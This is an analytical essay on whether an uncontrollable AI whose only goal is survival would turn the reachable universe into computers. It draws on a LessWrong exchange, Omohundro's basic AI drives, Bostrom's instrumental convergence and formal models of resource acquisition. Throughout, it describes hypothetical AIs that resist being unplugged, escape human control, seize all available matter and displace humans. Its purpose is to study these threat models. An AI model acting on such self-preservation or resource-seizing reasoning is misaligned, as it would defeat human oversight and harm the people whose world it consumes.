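# Would an AI that only wants to survive turn the reachable universe into a computer?

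## The question and the exchange that posed it

Writers on AI risk have long asked what a very capable artificial intelligence would do with the matter around it if nobody could stop it. A common answer is that it would keep building computers, because computing power helps with almost any goal. A narrower question is what the AI would do if its only goal were to exist for as long as possible. It might still turn everything within its reach into computers, or it might run out of things worth computing and have some other use for the matter, or none.

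The narrower question comes from a thread on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the informal debate about AI risk. On 17 April 2023 Karl von Wendt, a German writer of science fiction and children's books who publishes as Karl Olsberg, posted a short essay there, *Prediction* (2023). He predicted that any AI able to escape human control would turn the Earth into a giant computer, whatever goal its makers had given it, unless the goal had a deadline. His example was a "squiggle maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many worthless little objects as it can. Von Wendt argued that it would make none for a very long time, possibly millions or billions of years, because it would do better to raise its intelligence first.

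Several readers objected. One pointed out that a solid sphere is the worst shape for shedding heat and thought the computers would do better in orbit around the Sun. Von Wendt replied that he had meant the Earth's surface. Another objection was that more intelligence stops helping at some point. No AI can beat a human chess master after giving up a large enough handicap, such as a rook, so a giant factory seemed more likely than a giant computer. Von Wendt answered that for some tasks, such as predicting the future, more computing power always helps.

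The commenter raised the survival question in reply, writing that an AI would care only about tasks that bear on its own goal. If that goal were as simple as "exist as long as possible", the AI could "pretty soon research virtually everything that matters", and from then on it would consume the universe only to prolong its existence. The commenter also argued that beyond some size, computronium, the hypothetical matter that computes as well as physics allows, would endanger the AI itself, because the more of it there is, the more likely some part is to fail and revolt.

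Von Wendt conceded neither point. He replied that the AI could never be certain that no rival existed somewhere in the universe, so more intelligence would always be useful to it. He proposed guarding against the revolt with double-checking and redundant capacity, which would require still more computronium.

That is nearly the whole exchange, which runs to a few sentences on each side and includes no numbers. Eight days later, *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues including von Wendt, cited the essay as an example of "some speculations", which is fair. The comment is still worth pursuing because it separates two claims that are usually made together: that a powerful AI would want all the matter it could get, and that it would want the matter for computing.

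### Goals, computronium and singletons

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, including survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Von Wendt's essay applies the thesis, with computing power as the shared goal.

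Survival is normally an instrumental goal. An AI that wants paperclips protects itself because it can make more of them if it keeps working, and it would presumably accept its own destruction if that led to more paperclips. The AI in the comment has continued existence as its final goal and would not trade it for anything. It would use matter for computing, or for anything else, only if that helped it last longer.

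*Computronium*, a 2012 entry by JoshuaFox on the AI Alignment Forum wiki, gives the clearest case in which an AI would convert everything to computronium: its final goal is itself a calculation. For other goals, the entry sets two conditions. More computing must make the AI better at reaching its goal, and the matter, time and effort must not be worth more in some other use. A survival goal puts both conditions in doubt, because the AI may run out of useful things to compute and could use the same matter as fuel or shielding.

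In his 2012 paper, Bostrom defines a singleton roughly as an agent with no rival able to oppose it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, adds that a singleton is internally coordinated. This matters for the second half of the comment, because an AI with one of its parts in revolt may have no outside enemy but is no longer a singleton in the fuller sense.

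### The survival goal as a sum

"Exist as long as possible" is loose enough to cover several different goals. One way to tighten it is to divide the future into periods, say years, and add up the AI's chances of still existing in each of them:

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, S(t)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the probability that the AI exists in year $t$. It depends on the hazard $h_t$, which is the chance that the AI ceases to exist in year $t$ if it has survived until then:

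$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, the agent gives later years less weight. It equals $1/(1+r)$, where the discount rate $r$ is how much less the agent values a result for each year of delay.

With $\gamma$ below 1, the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the AI lasts. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, a discount rate of about 1% a year, so the limit is 100. If the hazard is a constant one in a thousand per year, $V$ is about 91. Cutting the hazard tenfold raises $V$ only to about 99, because a discount factor of 0.99 affects the sum exactly as an extra hazard of 1% a year would. That is ten times the original hazard, and the AI cannot reduce it.

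Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the ceiling. A year a trillion years from now then counts as much as next year, and the sum is the number of years the AI can expect to exist, which is 1,000 with the first hazard and 10,000 with the second. Any reduction in hazard, however slight, increases expected life, and if it lasts long enough it can justify an enormous effort. This version is the closest to the words of the comment. However, if the hazard falls fast enough, the sum is infinite, and the AI cannot use totals to rank two plans that both have infinite sums. It would need some further rule, such as preferring the plan that gives it the better chance of surviving forever.

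The formula also doesn't specify what counts as the AI existing. Bostrom suggested that for software that can copy itself and change bodies, keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival. A distant copy or a much-altered successor may or may not count as the AI. If neither does, spreading across the universe protects the original only indirectly, if at all.

### How much matter is within reach

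The reachable universe is the part of the universe that a probe leaving now could ever reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, so that beyond a certain distance the gap grows faster than even light can close it. Cosmologists know the limit as the event horizon, which *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. In terms of present-day distances it is

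$$r = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

where $t_0$ is the present, $c$ is the speed of light and $a(t)$ is the scale factor, the size of the universe at time $t$ relative to its size today. Because $a(t)$ eventually grows exponentially, the integral comes to a finite distance. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, calculated it as 16.59 billion light-years, give or take 0.18 billion.

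The observable universe has a radius of about 47 billion light-years, so the reachable part is a little over 4% of its volume. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a small patch of sky, already lie outside the reachable part. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls this reachable region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least $10^{21}$ stars.

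These figures assume travel at the speed of light. A probe that held half that speed relative to the galaxies it passed would get half as far and could reach an eighth of the volume. The figures also assume that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) describes galaxy survey measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument that point to dark energy changing over time. If the acceleration eventually died away, the horizon would disappear and more of the universe would come within reach. The figure of 16.6 billion light-years is therefore a good current estimate under the standard model of cosmology, but it could change.

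An AI could also reach galaxies that could never communicate with its starting point. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilization expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal to the home galaxy. An AI that expanded faster than this and turned everything it reached into computronium would therefore have a great many separate computers rather than one the size of the reachable universe, and most of them could never send a result back to where the expansion began.

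A reader in the 2023 thread asked why the AI would not discount the future too heavily to put off its goal for so long. Von Wendt granted that discounting could defeat his argument in some cases, but replied that a universe of squiggles is better than an Earth of squiggles by so huge a factor that even a high discount rate would justify waiting, at least for a while. The factor is very roughly $10^{26}$ if one compares the mass of Ord's stars with the mass of the Earth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, though, a gain $10^{26}$ times larger justifies a wait of only about 6,000 years, in which light crosses less than a tenth of the Milky Way. A wait of ten billion years is justified only if the rate is below about six parts in a billion per year. So an AI that holds back for the sake of the whole reachable universe must have a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1 or extremely close to it. A survival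 goal avoids part of this difficulty because the AI gets what it values in every year that it exists, including years of research, and has nothing to postpone.

### Four possible outcomes

The possible answers differ in how much matter the AI takes and in how much of that matter computes.

If von Wendt's view is extended from the Earth to the reachable universe, the AI takes everything and turns nearly all of it into a computer, because more research is always useful. The commenter also expects the AI to take everything, but to turn most of it into shielding, spare parts and fuel that it uses slowly. The two outcomes would be about equally bad for anyone living on a planet in the way. Von Wendt expected his giant computer to wipe out all biological life, if only through its heat, and the commenter, who predicted a giant factory instead, remarked that it was no better for us.

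The AI might instead limit its own size, even though more matter is available and would be useful, because a larger machine would put it in more danger than a smaller one. The limit could apply to everything the AI has to run and guard, or only to computers, in which case the AI could keep hoarding inert matter. The commenter probably meant the second kind of limit, since the same comment describes the AI devouring the universe.

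Finally, the AI might take little because its goal gives it no reason to take more. Nobody in the thread defended this possibility. From outside, such an AI would be hard to tell apart from one that stays small for its own safety. But if a better method of keeping large machines reliable became available, only the AI that had stayed small for safety would start to grow.

All of this assumes an AI that could take everything if it chose to. O'Connell and colleagues call an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter every human attempt to correct or stop it, and von Wendt's prediction applies only to AIs of that kind. Spreading between galaxies is a further step, but it may not require much more ability. Bostrom proposed a threshold for it, the set of skills with which a patient singleton, careful about threats to its existence, could take over much of the accessible universe. According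 to *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence appears to meet that threshold already. We can ask what an uncontrollable AI would do with the universe without settling whether anyone will build one. Such an AI could still have no way to find out that it has no rivals, and von Wendt's first reply to the comment depends entirely on that possibility.

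## The case that the universe becomes a computer

An AI that knew it was alone in the universe would still have reasons to build enormous computers. Most of these reasons are older than von Wendt's essay and come from the argument for instrumental convergence.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described drives that advanced AI systems of any design would have unless something explicitly counteracted them. The usual illustration is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players, as described in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its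 play, and to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors. Nobody would need to program the robot to value survival or money, because both would help it win.

Omohundro (2016) later reduced each drive to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. Similar conditionals cover improving one's algorithms, copying oneself and resisting changes to one's goal. The exceptions are "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

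A survival goal has to meet the same conditions, so more resources and better algorithms must both help the AI last longer. Both conditions seem likely to hold for an AI that has just escaped human control and has enemies nearby. It is less obvious that both would still hold once the AI owned a galaxy.

Omohundro singled out self-improvement among the drives. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that an AI that improves itself makes all its later actions more effective. An efficiency gain takes resources once and helps for the rest of the system's life, so an AI that expects to exist for billions of years would have an unusually strong reason to improve itself early. Forbidding self-improvement might not prevent it. Omohundro (2008) imagined a system with a built-in "revulsion" to changing its own code and pointed out that it could instead build improved versions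 of itself or hand the work to outside assistants.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Most of them lie beyond the Earth, and an AI that reaches them early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them, so Omohundro expected such systems to explore space and try to get everywhere first. The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, also lists "virtualization of the physical" among the effects of a drive for efficiency, which presumably means replacing physical objects with computation. This is the closest Omohundro comes to the idea of a universe of computers. A chess robot can play without a wooden board, but an AI that wants real paperclips can't switch to simulated ones without giving up its goal.

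### Why expansion pays even when it gains little

Bostrom's 2012 paper makes much of the same argument with more qualifications. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so most agents have some reason to improve their own minds. But intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and Bostrom did not expect an agent to acquire kinds of intelligence it had no use for. He thought more intelligence would be very valuable in one special case, where the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. The AI in von Wendt's essay fits that description.

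A singleton would also have reason to perfect its technology, including von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Bostrom's argument about resources depends on these probes. He was responding to the idea that an AI without competitors would stop acquiring resources at some modest level, perhaps once it had enough hardware to run its own mind.

An agent with mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal. It could run its mind faster or for longer, build backup systems, or defend whatever it cares about. These projects could easily use up more than one planet.

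Taking twice as much territory normally requires roughly twice the resources. But a probe that copies itself builds the next probes from material it finds on arrival, so the sender only has to supply the resources to build and launch one successful probe, however many galaxies its descendants reach. The sender can therefore compare the combined value of everything the probes reach with the resources used for the first one. If they eventually reach all of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimated, the average galaxy needs to be worth only one twenty-billionth as much to the sender as those resources.

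This is why Bostrom could say that expansion might continue indefinitely even under "steeply declining returns". Suppose the second galaxy is worth half as much to the AI as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The last of the 20 billion galaxies is worth almost nothing, but together they are worth about 24 times as much as the first. If the value falls faster, so that each galaxy is worth half the one before, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first. Launching the probe is still worthwhile if the first galaxy is worth more than half of the resources the probe uses. The later galaxies take nothing more from the sender, so it has no reason to stop the probes. According to a footnote of Bostrom's, discounting does not change this, because it reduces the value of the resources a future probe would use as much as the value of what it would gain.

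If an AI doesn't discount future survival, even a tiny gain can justify expanding. An AI with a constant one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year can expect to exist for a million years. If the resources of other galaxies cut that chance by a millionth of its value, they add about one year to its expected lifespan. That gain justifies a launch even if the launch might destroy the AI, provided that risk is below one in a million.

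Bostrom extended the argument to an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argued that it would still harvest distant galaxies, both to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources at home and to keep strengthening its home's defences. An AI that counts only its original hardware as itself would be in nearly the same position.

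The argument weakens with distance, though, because computers in the farther galaxies could never send their research results home. Even if probes travelled at almost the speed of light, results could return only from within half the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, a region with an eighth of its volume. That region still contains about 2.5 billion galaxies, so the agent would still use a very large amount of matter. The galaxies beyond it might serve as an outer line of defence.

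Bostrom's reasoning also assumes that sending out copies doesn't harm the AI that sends them. If every new generation of probes carried some risk of turning against the AI that sent it, the total risk would grow with the number of copies. The AI might then stop expanding if the benefit of each further copy fell steeply. Bostrom listed other exceptions. An agent whose probes take a lot of resources to build may find expansion not worthwhile, and one that starts late may find that others already hold everything. If an agent can't tell whether it has powerful rivals, its choice also involves strategic considerations that Bostrom said nobody yet fully understood.

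### Infrastructure profusion and the Riemann hypothesis

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for one way an AI project could go fatally wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, a chapter summary from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 8*, describes it as an AI pursuing some goal by redirecting most resources to infrastructure, at our expense. The AI may have a harmless goal and no wish to hurt anyone, but it builds so much equipment for reaching the goal that it leaves no room for people.

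In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. It turns the solar system into computronium to help it search for a proof. A LessWrong wiki entry lists Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as a possible source of the idea. In Minsky's version, the AI consumes the Earth to build supercomputers.

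The hypothesis was still open when Bostrom wrote. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

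The example needs a new problem, but the reasoning applies to any calculation that is hard enough or never ends, such as computing the digits of pi. Even a finished proof might not be enough for an AI whose only goal was to have a correct one. Understanding AI noted that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Mathematicians can accept that much doubt, but such an AI might keep building computers to reduce it, just as Bostrom thought an AI asked for 32 paperclips might keep checking them.

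Computronium is also unusually likely in the Riemann example, because the AI's task is itself a calculation. Infrastructure profusion includes more than computers. An AI that makes paperclips would need mines, factories and power stations, which could crowd us out just as thoroughly.

### Why intelligence might come first

Von Wendt argues that an AI would build computers before anything else, whatever its goal. His squiggle maximizer could turn the Earth into squiggles with fairly ordinary robot factories. It could make vastly more of them by converting the reachable universe, but that would take far better technology. There might be even better plans, such as beating the speed of light or creating new universes that consist only of squiggles, both of which von Wendt mentions. If the AI started production at once, it would commit itself to the best plan it had thought of so far, which might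 be a poor one. So it would first improve its own intelligence to find better plans, and for that it would need more computing power.

Von Wendt granted that the AI could make squiggles and increase its intelligence at the same time, but it would always have to decide how to divide its resources between them. He thought putting intelligence first would usually be best because matter used on an inferior plan is wasted. The AI would switch to making squiggles only when further research began to lower its chance of making as many as possible in the time left. He arrived at a delay of millions or billions of years by assuming that intelligence has no absolute limit and that the AI can never be certain it has no rival.

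He also rejected the idea that several AIs with different goals would share the Earth. People cooperate because each has skills or resources that others lack. He thought an AI with enough computing power could acquire any skill, so it would gain nothing by leaving some of that power to another AI, and the winner of the race would end up with all of it.

A simple calculation shows why the delay could be so long. Suppose the AI has $T$ years in all. It spends the first $s$ years on research and the rest on production, at a yearly rate $E(s)$ that depends on how much research it has done. Its total output is

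$$Q(s) = E(s)\,(T-s)$$

and it should continue its research for as long as

$$\frac{E'(s)}{E(s)} > \frac{1}{T-s}$$

The left side is the proportional gain in productivity from another year of research. The right side is that year as a fraction of the time remaining. With ten billion years left, the AI should keep researching as long as each year of research raises its productivity by more than one part in ten billion.

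How long that lasts depends on how research affects productivity. If productivity grows only as the tenth root of research time, doubling the time raises productivity by about 7%, and the AI should still do research for about the first 900 million years. That supports von Wendt. But suppose productivity has a ceiling, the AI starts far below it, and each thousand years of research closes half of the remaining gap. The AI should then stop researching after about 23,000 years. So the prediction of an extremely long delay depends on the assumption that intelligence, or at least its benefits, has no limit. Von Wendt's essay states this assumption without defending it.

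The calculation fits an AI that wants squiggles better than one that wants to survive. An AI with a survival goal has to stay alive during the research as well as after it, so it can't put off protection for millions of years while it thinks. It has reason to do research first only where research lowers its risk of being destroyed more than the same effort spent on shielding or repairs.

### A formal model of taking resources

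Omohundro and Bostrom made their case mostly in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of it into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Their model universe consists of $n$ separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may consume resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its score is the sum of what it thinks of each region's final state $s_i$:

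$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent chooses the strategy with the highest score among all those that its resources allow.

The theorems concern a region the agent doesn't care about, meaning that $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defined a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in such a region that may need resources at the start but causes no lasting loss of them, and that produces something new along the way. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least as much.

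They first proved that if a cheap lunch in that region is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy produces resources there. This result is weak because another strategy might be just as good and leave the region alone. Their second theorem rules that out when the resources are useful. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without anything from the region. If a cheap lunch there would supply what the agent needs to score more than $u$ elsewhere, then every best strategy takes resources from the region.

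A third theorem allows the agent to care about the region a little. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference that the region's own state can make to the score. The agent will still exploit the region if the resources make possible a strategy $b$ elsewhere with

$$U(b) > u + \Delta_i$$

So mild concern for a place does not protect it if its resources are valuable enough somewhere else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy world they called the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of symbols that start as 0, 1 or X, with X representing disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It tries to end up with as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, it burns every 0 and 1, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.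 In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0, and either burns the others or turns them into 1s. If people lived in one of the regions and had their own views about how it should be arranged, they would lose out whether or not the agent cared about that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that space holds so many resources that a powerful AI would leave us alone. They replied that plentiful energy elsewhere doesn't make the Earth's energy worthless. Each square metre of land receives roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about ten times that amount. To show that an AI would ignore us, Tipler would have to show that collecting this energy isn't worth the resources it takes. The reply is good as long as the AI has some use for more energy.

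The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted, and Omohundro called their analysis "a great start". They show that the informal argument is consistent and make its assumptions clear. The agent must in effect know everything, because it always picks the best strategy. It also stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent its death only by adding a rule that some states leave it with no useful actions, so survival as a final goal does not fit the model naturally. Extra resources also cannot harm the agent, because it can store unlimited amounts without using any up and nothing it owns can turn against it.

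An agent that already knows its best strategy also has little reason to build a computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a result about taking resources, and in the Bit Universe the agent uses the neglected region as fuel. They could represent computing power only crudely, by letting an agent act more often once it held certain resources. They suggested that a later model of agents with limited reasoning might show a general incentive to acquire computing power.

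### The 2025 restatement

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher at the institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods would give a superintelligence a large and unpredictable set of goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online companion, they wrote that such an AI would want to push technology to its physical limits, claim all the stars as resources, and run on much more powerful computers, because more intelligence would help it find better solutions to all its other problems. It would also prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, since sharing would leave less for any goal that can never be fully satisfied.

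Yudkowsky and Soares gave a reason an AI might build computronium that the earlier writers had not stressed. An AI that grew out of a language model might care about its own internal workings and want to be larger or smarter as an end in itself. Computing would then be part of its final goal, so it would want bigger computers even after solving every practical problem.

Their argument relies heavily on the AI having many goals. If an AI has thousands of strange preferences, one of them is likely to be open-ended, and one may be enough to make it want everything. An AI that wants only to survive has a single goal, so the argument has to work for that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also expected an AI to prefer fast plans to slow ones, other things being equal, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. This is a reason not to wait, but it doesn't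 contradict von Wendt, whose AI waits only because it expects a much better result.

Another page of the companion, *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, compares three AIs. One wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, another wants to fill the universe with diamond, and the third wants its reward button to stay pressed. All three would benefit from filling the world with factories, which would make computers for the first, diamonds for the second, and walls, robots or weapons for the third. Yudkowsky and Soares said it was easy to predict that an AI would build a great deal of infrastructure. They didn't say that all of it would be used for computing, and in two of their three examples most of it wouldn't need to be.

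### From taking matter to computing with it

The case that an AI would take resources is therefore stronger than the case that it would turn them into computers. If spare matter has any use and takes almost no effort to collect, an AI has a reason to collect it. To conclude that the AI would compute with nearly all of that matter, one must also show that computing is the best use for nearly all of it.

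Von Wendt's reply about chess is that more computing power always helps with some tasks. Even if survival is such a task, that would show only that a larger computer would always be of some use, and more fuel or thicker shielding might be of greater use. Omohundro's rule for such choices is the resource balance principle, under which a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would do the same amount of good in every use. If one use would gain more than the others, the system shifts resources to it until the gains are equal.

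Suppose an AI has one Earth mass of computers and one Earth mass of everything else, and adding a little to either would benefit it equally. As it grows, the benefit of adding more computers is inversely proportional to the square of their mass, while the benefit of adding more of everything else is inversely proportional to its mass. If the AI keeps these benefits equal, it will have ten trillion Earth masses of computers by the time it holds $10^{26}$ Earth masses, roughly the mass of all the stars in the reachable universe. It would still gain by adding more computers, but they would make up only one part in ten trillion of what it owns. If the two rates were swapped, nearly everything it owns would be a computer.

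Omohundro applied similar reasoning to thinking. A system can think about what to do, and then about how best to think about it, but Omohundro explained that this regress ends when acting has a higher expected value than thinking further. That point may come very late for an AI whose goal is an endless calculation, since calculating is how it pursues that goal. An AI that wants to survive could also use its matter as fuel, shielding or spare parts, and the arguments for instrumental convergence do not show that computing would be worth more to it than these uses.

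## The case that research ends and matter becomes fuel and protection

The comment that raised the survival question describes an AI that learns what it needs to know, then follows a routine for the rest of time, using up matter to keep itself in existence. The commenter gave no argument for why the AI would move from learning to routine. Decision theory supplies one, because it lets us calculate what a piece of knowledge is worth to an agent.

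### Knowledge that changes no decision

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides. Let $a$ be an action, $x$ whatever the agent might find out, and $U$ the thing it wants, such as years of existence. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a)$$

The first term is what the agent expects if it learns $x$ and then picks the best action. The second is what it expects if it picks now.

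Suppose an AI must spend the next million years either close to a star or deep inside a moon. The moon gives it a 90% chance of surviving, whatever the star does. Staying near the star gives it a 99% chance if the star is quiet and a 50% chance if the star flares violently, and the AI thinks violent flares are 20% likely. Without studying the star, the AI has an 89.2% chance of surviving near it, so it chooses the moon. If it could first learn whether the star flares violently, it would stay near a quiet star and move to the moon otherwise, which would raise its overall chance by 7.2 percentage points, to 97.2%.

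Good enough protection can make knowledge of a danger useless. Suppose the AI now improves its shelter in the moon until its chance of surviving there is 99.5%. It would choose the moon whatever it learned about the star, so even a perfect forecast of the star's behaviour would not improve its chance of survival.

Bostrom points out in a footnote that, in the standard models, information never has negative value, and it has zero value if it will never affect a decision. These models assume that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. Unlike a curious physicist, the AI in the comment would not want to know how the universe began if the answer made no difference to anything.

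Research also takes time and energy, so the AI would stop while research still had some value, once the same resources would do more for its survival as fuel or shielding. Bostrom similarly suggests that a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresaw no use for it or expected development to take more resources than the result was worth.

Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, because it has less information to process once it stays in one place. An AI that had settled on its shelters and maintenance routine could likewise take apart most of its research computers and keep the pieces as spares.

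The sea squirt runs a risk by doing this, because it can't work out what to do about a new predator. The species survives anyway because there are so many sea squirts. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a theoretical paper on what it would take for anything to survive forever, distinguishes natural selection, which relies on numbers, from a civilisation or a single individual, which has to rely on intelligence. An AI with only one body would therefore be unwise to copy the sea squirt. The commenter's prediction is more believable for an AI that has already spread copies of itself widely enough to survive a few mistakes.

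### What there is to find out

To survive as long as possible, an AI would need to know the laws of physics, at least those that determine what can destroy it and how long matter lasts. It would need to know about the dangers around it, such as comets and exploding stars, and how its own design could fail. It would also have to learn to build shelters, power supplies and repair systems.

Engineering looks like the easiest of these to finish, because there is a limit to how much better a design can get, even if the number of possible designs is endless. If a power supply already turns 99% of its fuel into useful energy, new discoveries can recover at most the remaining 1%. Computing has a similar limit, the Landauer limit, which is the least energy needed to erase one bit at a given temperature.

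Dangers from outside are harder, because the AI has to keep watching for them, but this doesn't require an ever larger computer. The AI doesn't need the best possible prediction, even though von Wendt was probably right to list predicting the future among the tasks that more computing always improves. If it takes ten years to push a comet off course, a forecast that reaches a million years ahead doesn't change when the AI must act. A network of telescopes and some fairly ordinary computers might be enough, provided they never stopped working.

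An AI may struggle to declare physics finished because it may have no way to tell what it has missed. Some of the missing evidence could be very hard to get. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has said that studying quantum gravity would take a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way, and small changes in dark energy might not show up for billions of years. An AI that insisted on settling such questions would use an enormous amount of matter, but much of it would go into instruments rather than computers. A larger computer helps most when the AI already has the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it.

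The AI's own design may be its hardest research topic, because an AI that keeps improving itself always has a new system to check. *Survival Strategies* warns that surviving through intelligence runs into problems when the agent can modify itself. The AI could stop changing itself, but even then it could check its existing design over and over, like Bostrom's AI that has made its 32 paperclips and keeps testing them. But Bostrom's AI does this only as long as no other action has a higher expected value, and an AI that wants to survive will usually have a better option. After a thousand checks, another metre of shielding is likely to protect the AI more than another check would.

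The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues the opposite, that it would be "profoundly weird" for history to be an era of thinking followed by an era of doing. It says that mathematics shows no sign of running out of interesting problems, that the question of how to think better has no final answer, and that most of what advanced minds do and enjoy is thinking.

This argument is persuasive about minds that care about intellectual projects, as ours do, but less so about an AI that only wants to go on existing, which could leave many interesting problems unsolved. The commenter claimed only that the AI would learn virtually everything that mattered to its goal. The essay also allows that a burst of growth might be followed by a long era of slower growth, and suggests comparing what would be gained and given up by doing a little more thinking or a little more acting. For an AI that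 only wants to survive, more research would probably be well worth doing while serious dangers remained unidentified, and hardly worth doing afterwards.

Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that people want a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake, which is not the most efficient way to divide effort between looking for better methods and using the best one found so far. He expected a paperclip maximizer to put some resources into finding better methods, but only to make more paperclips. A reader commenting on *Complex value systems are required to realize* objected that such an AI would not explore first and exploit afterwards, because expanding through the galaxy is itself exploration. That is a fair objection to a clean break between the two stages, since an AI can't have mapped the comets around a star it has not reached. But mapping more comets is routine work, and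 a probe can carry methods the AI perfected long before.

Expansion also tends to make research a smaller share of the matter the AI uses. The AI has to invent a good shelter only once, since every probe can carry the plans, but it has to build one at each new site. Suppose the research takes a thousand planets' worth of computers, and the AI then builds one planet's worth of shelter, fuel tanks and spare parts around each of the $10^{21}$ stars in Ord's estimate. The research computers would make up one part in $10^{18}$ of the total. Computing would remain the main use of matter only if research kept growing along with the territory and kept helping the AI survive enough to justify the matter it used.

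### Escaping the end of the universe

Research into how to escape the universe might justify that much effort. If the universe will eventually destroy everything in it, an AI that wants to exist for as long as possible has a reason to get out, and if it doesn't discount the future, no amount of resources may seem too much to use. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal life outweighs anything finite.

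The universe could end in several ways. In a heat death, matter decays, black holes evaporate and all activity stops, perhaps $10^{100}$ years from now or much later. In a Big Crunch, gravity pulls everything back together. In a Big Rip, which one model puts about 20 billion years away, the expansion becomes infinitely fast. In vacuum decay, space falls into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying every object it reaches.

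Physicists and futurists have suggested dozens of ways to escape the end of the universe. Tipler proposed using the energy of a collapsing universe to perform infinitely many computations before it ends. Lee Smolin's theory that black holes give rise to new universes has led others to suggest making one and sending data into it. Other ideas include moving to a parallel universe, using wormholes to travel into the past, and shifting enough mass to change how space expands. An AI could also run ever more slowly on whatever particles remained, but that would only delay its end unless it could complete infinitely many steps in the time available.

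Tipler's proposal depends on a universe that collapses, and he published it before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. Most of the other proposals depend on physics that nobody has established. An AI might find that one of them works, or it might prove that none can, in which case further research into escapes would have no value.

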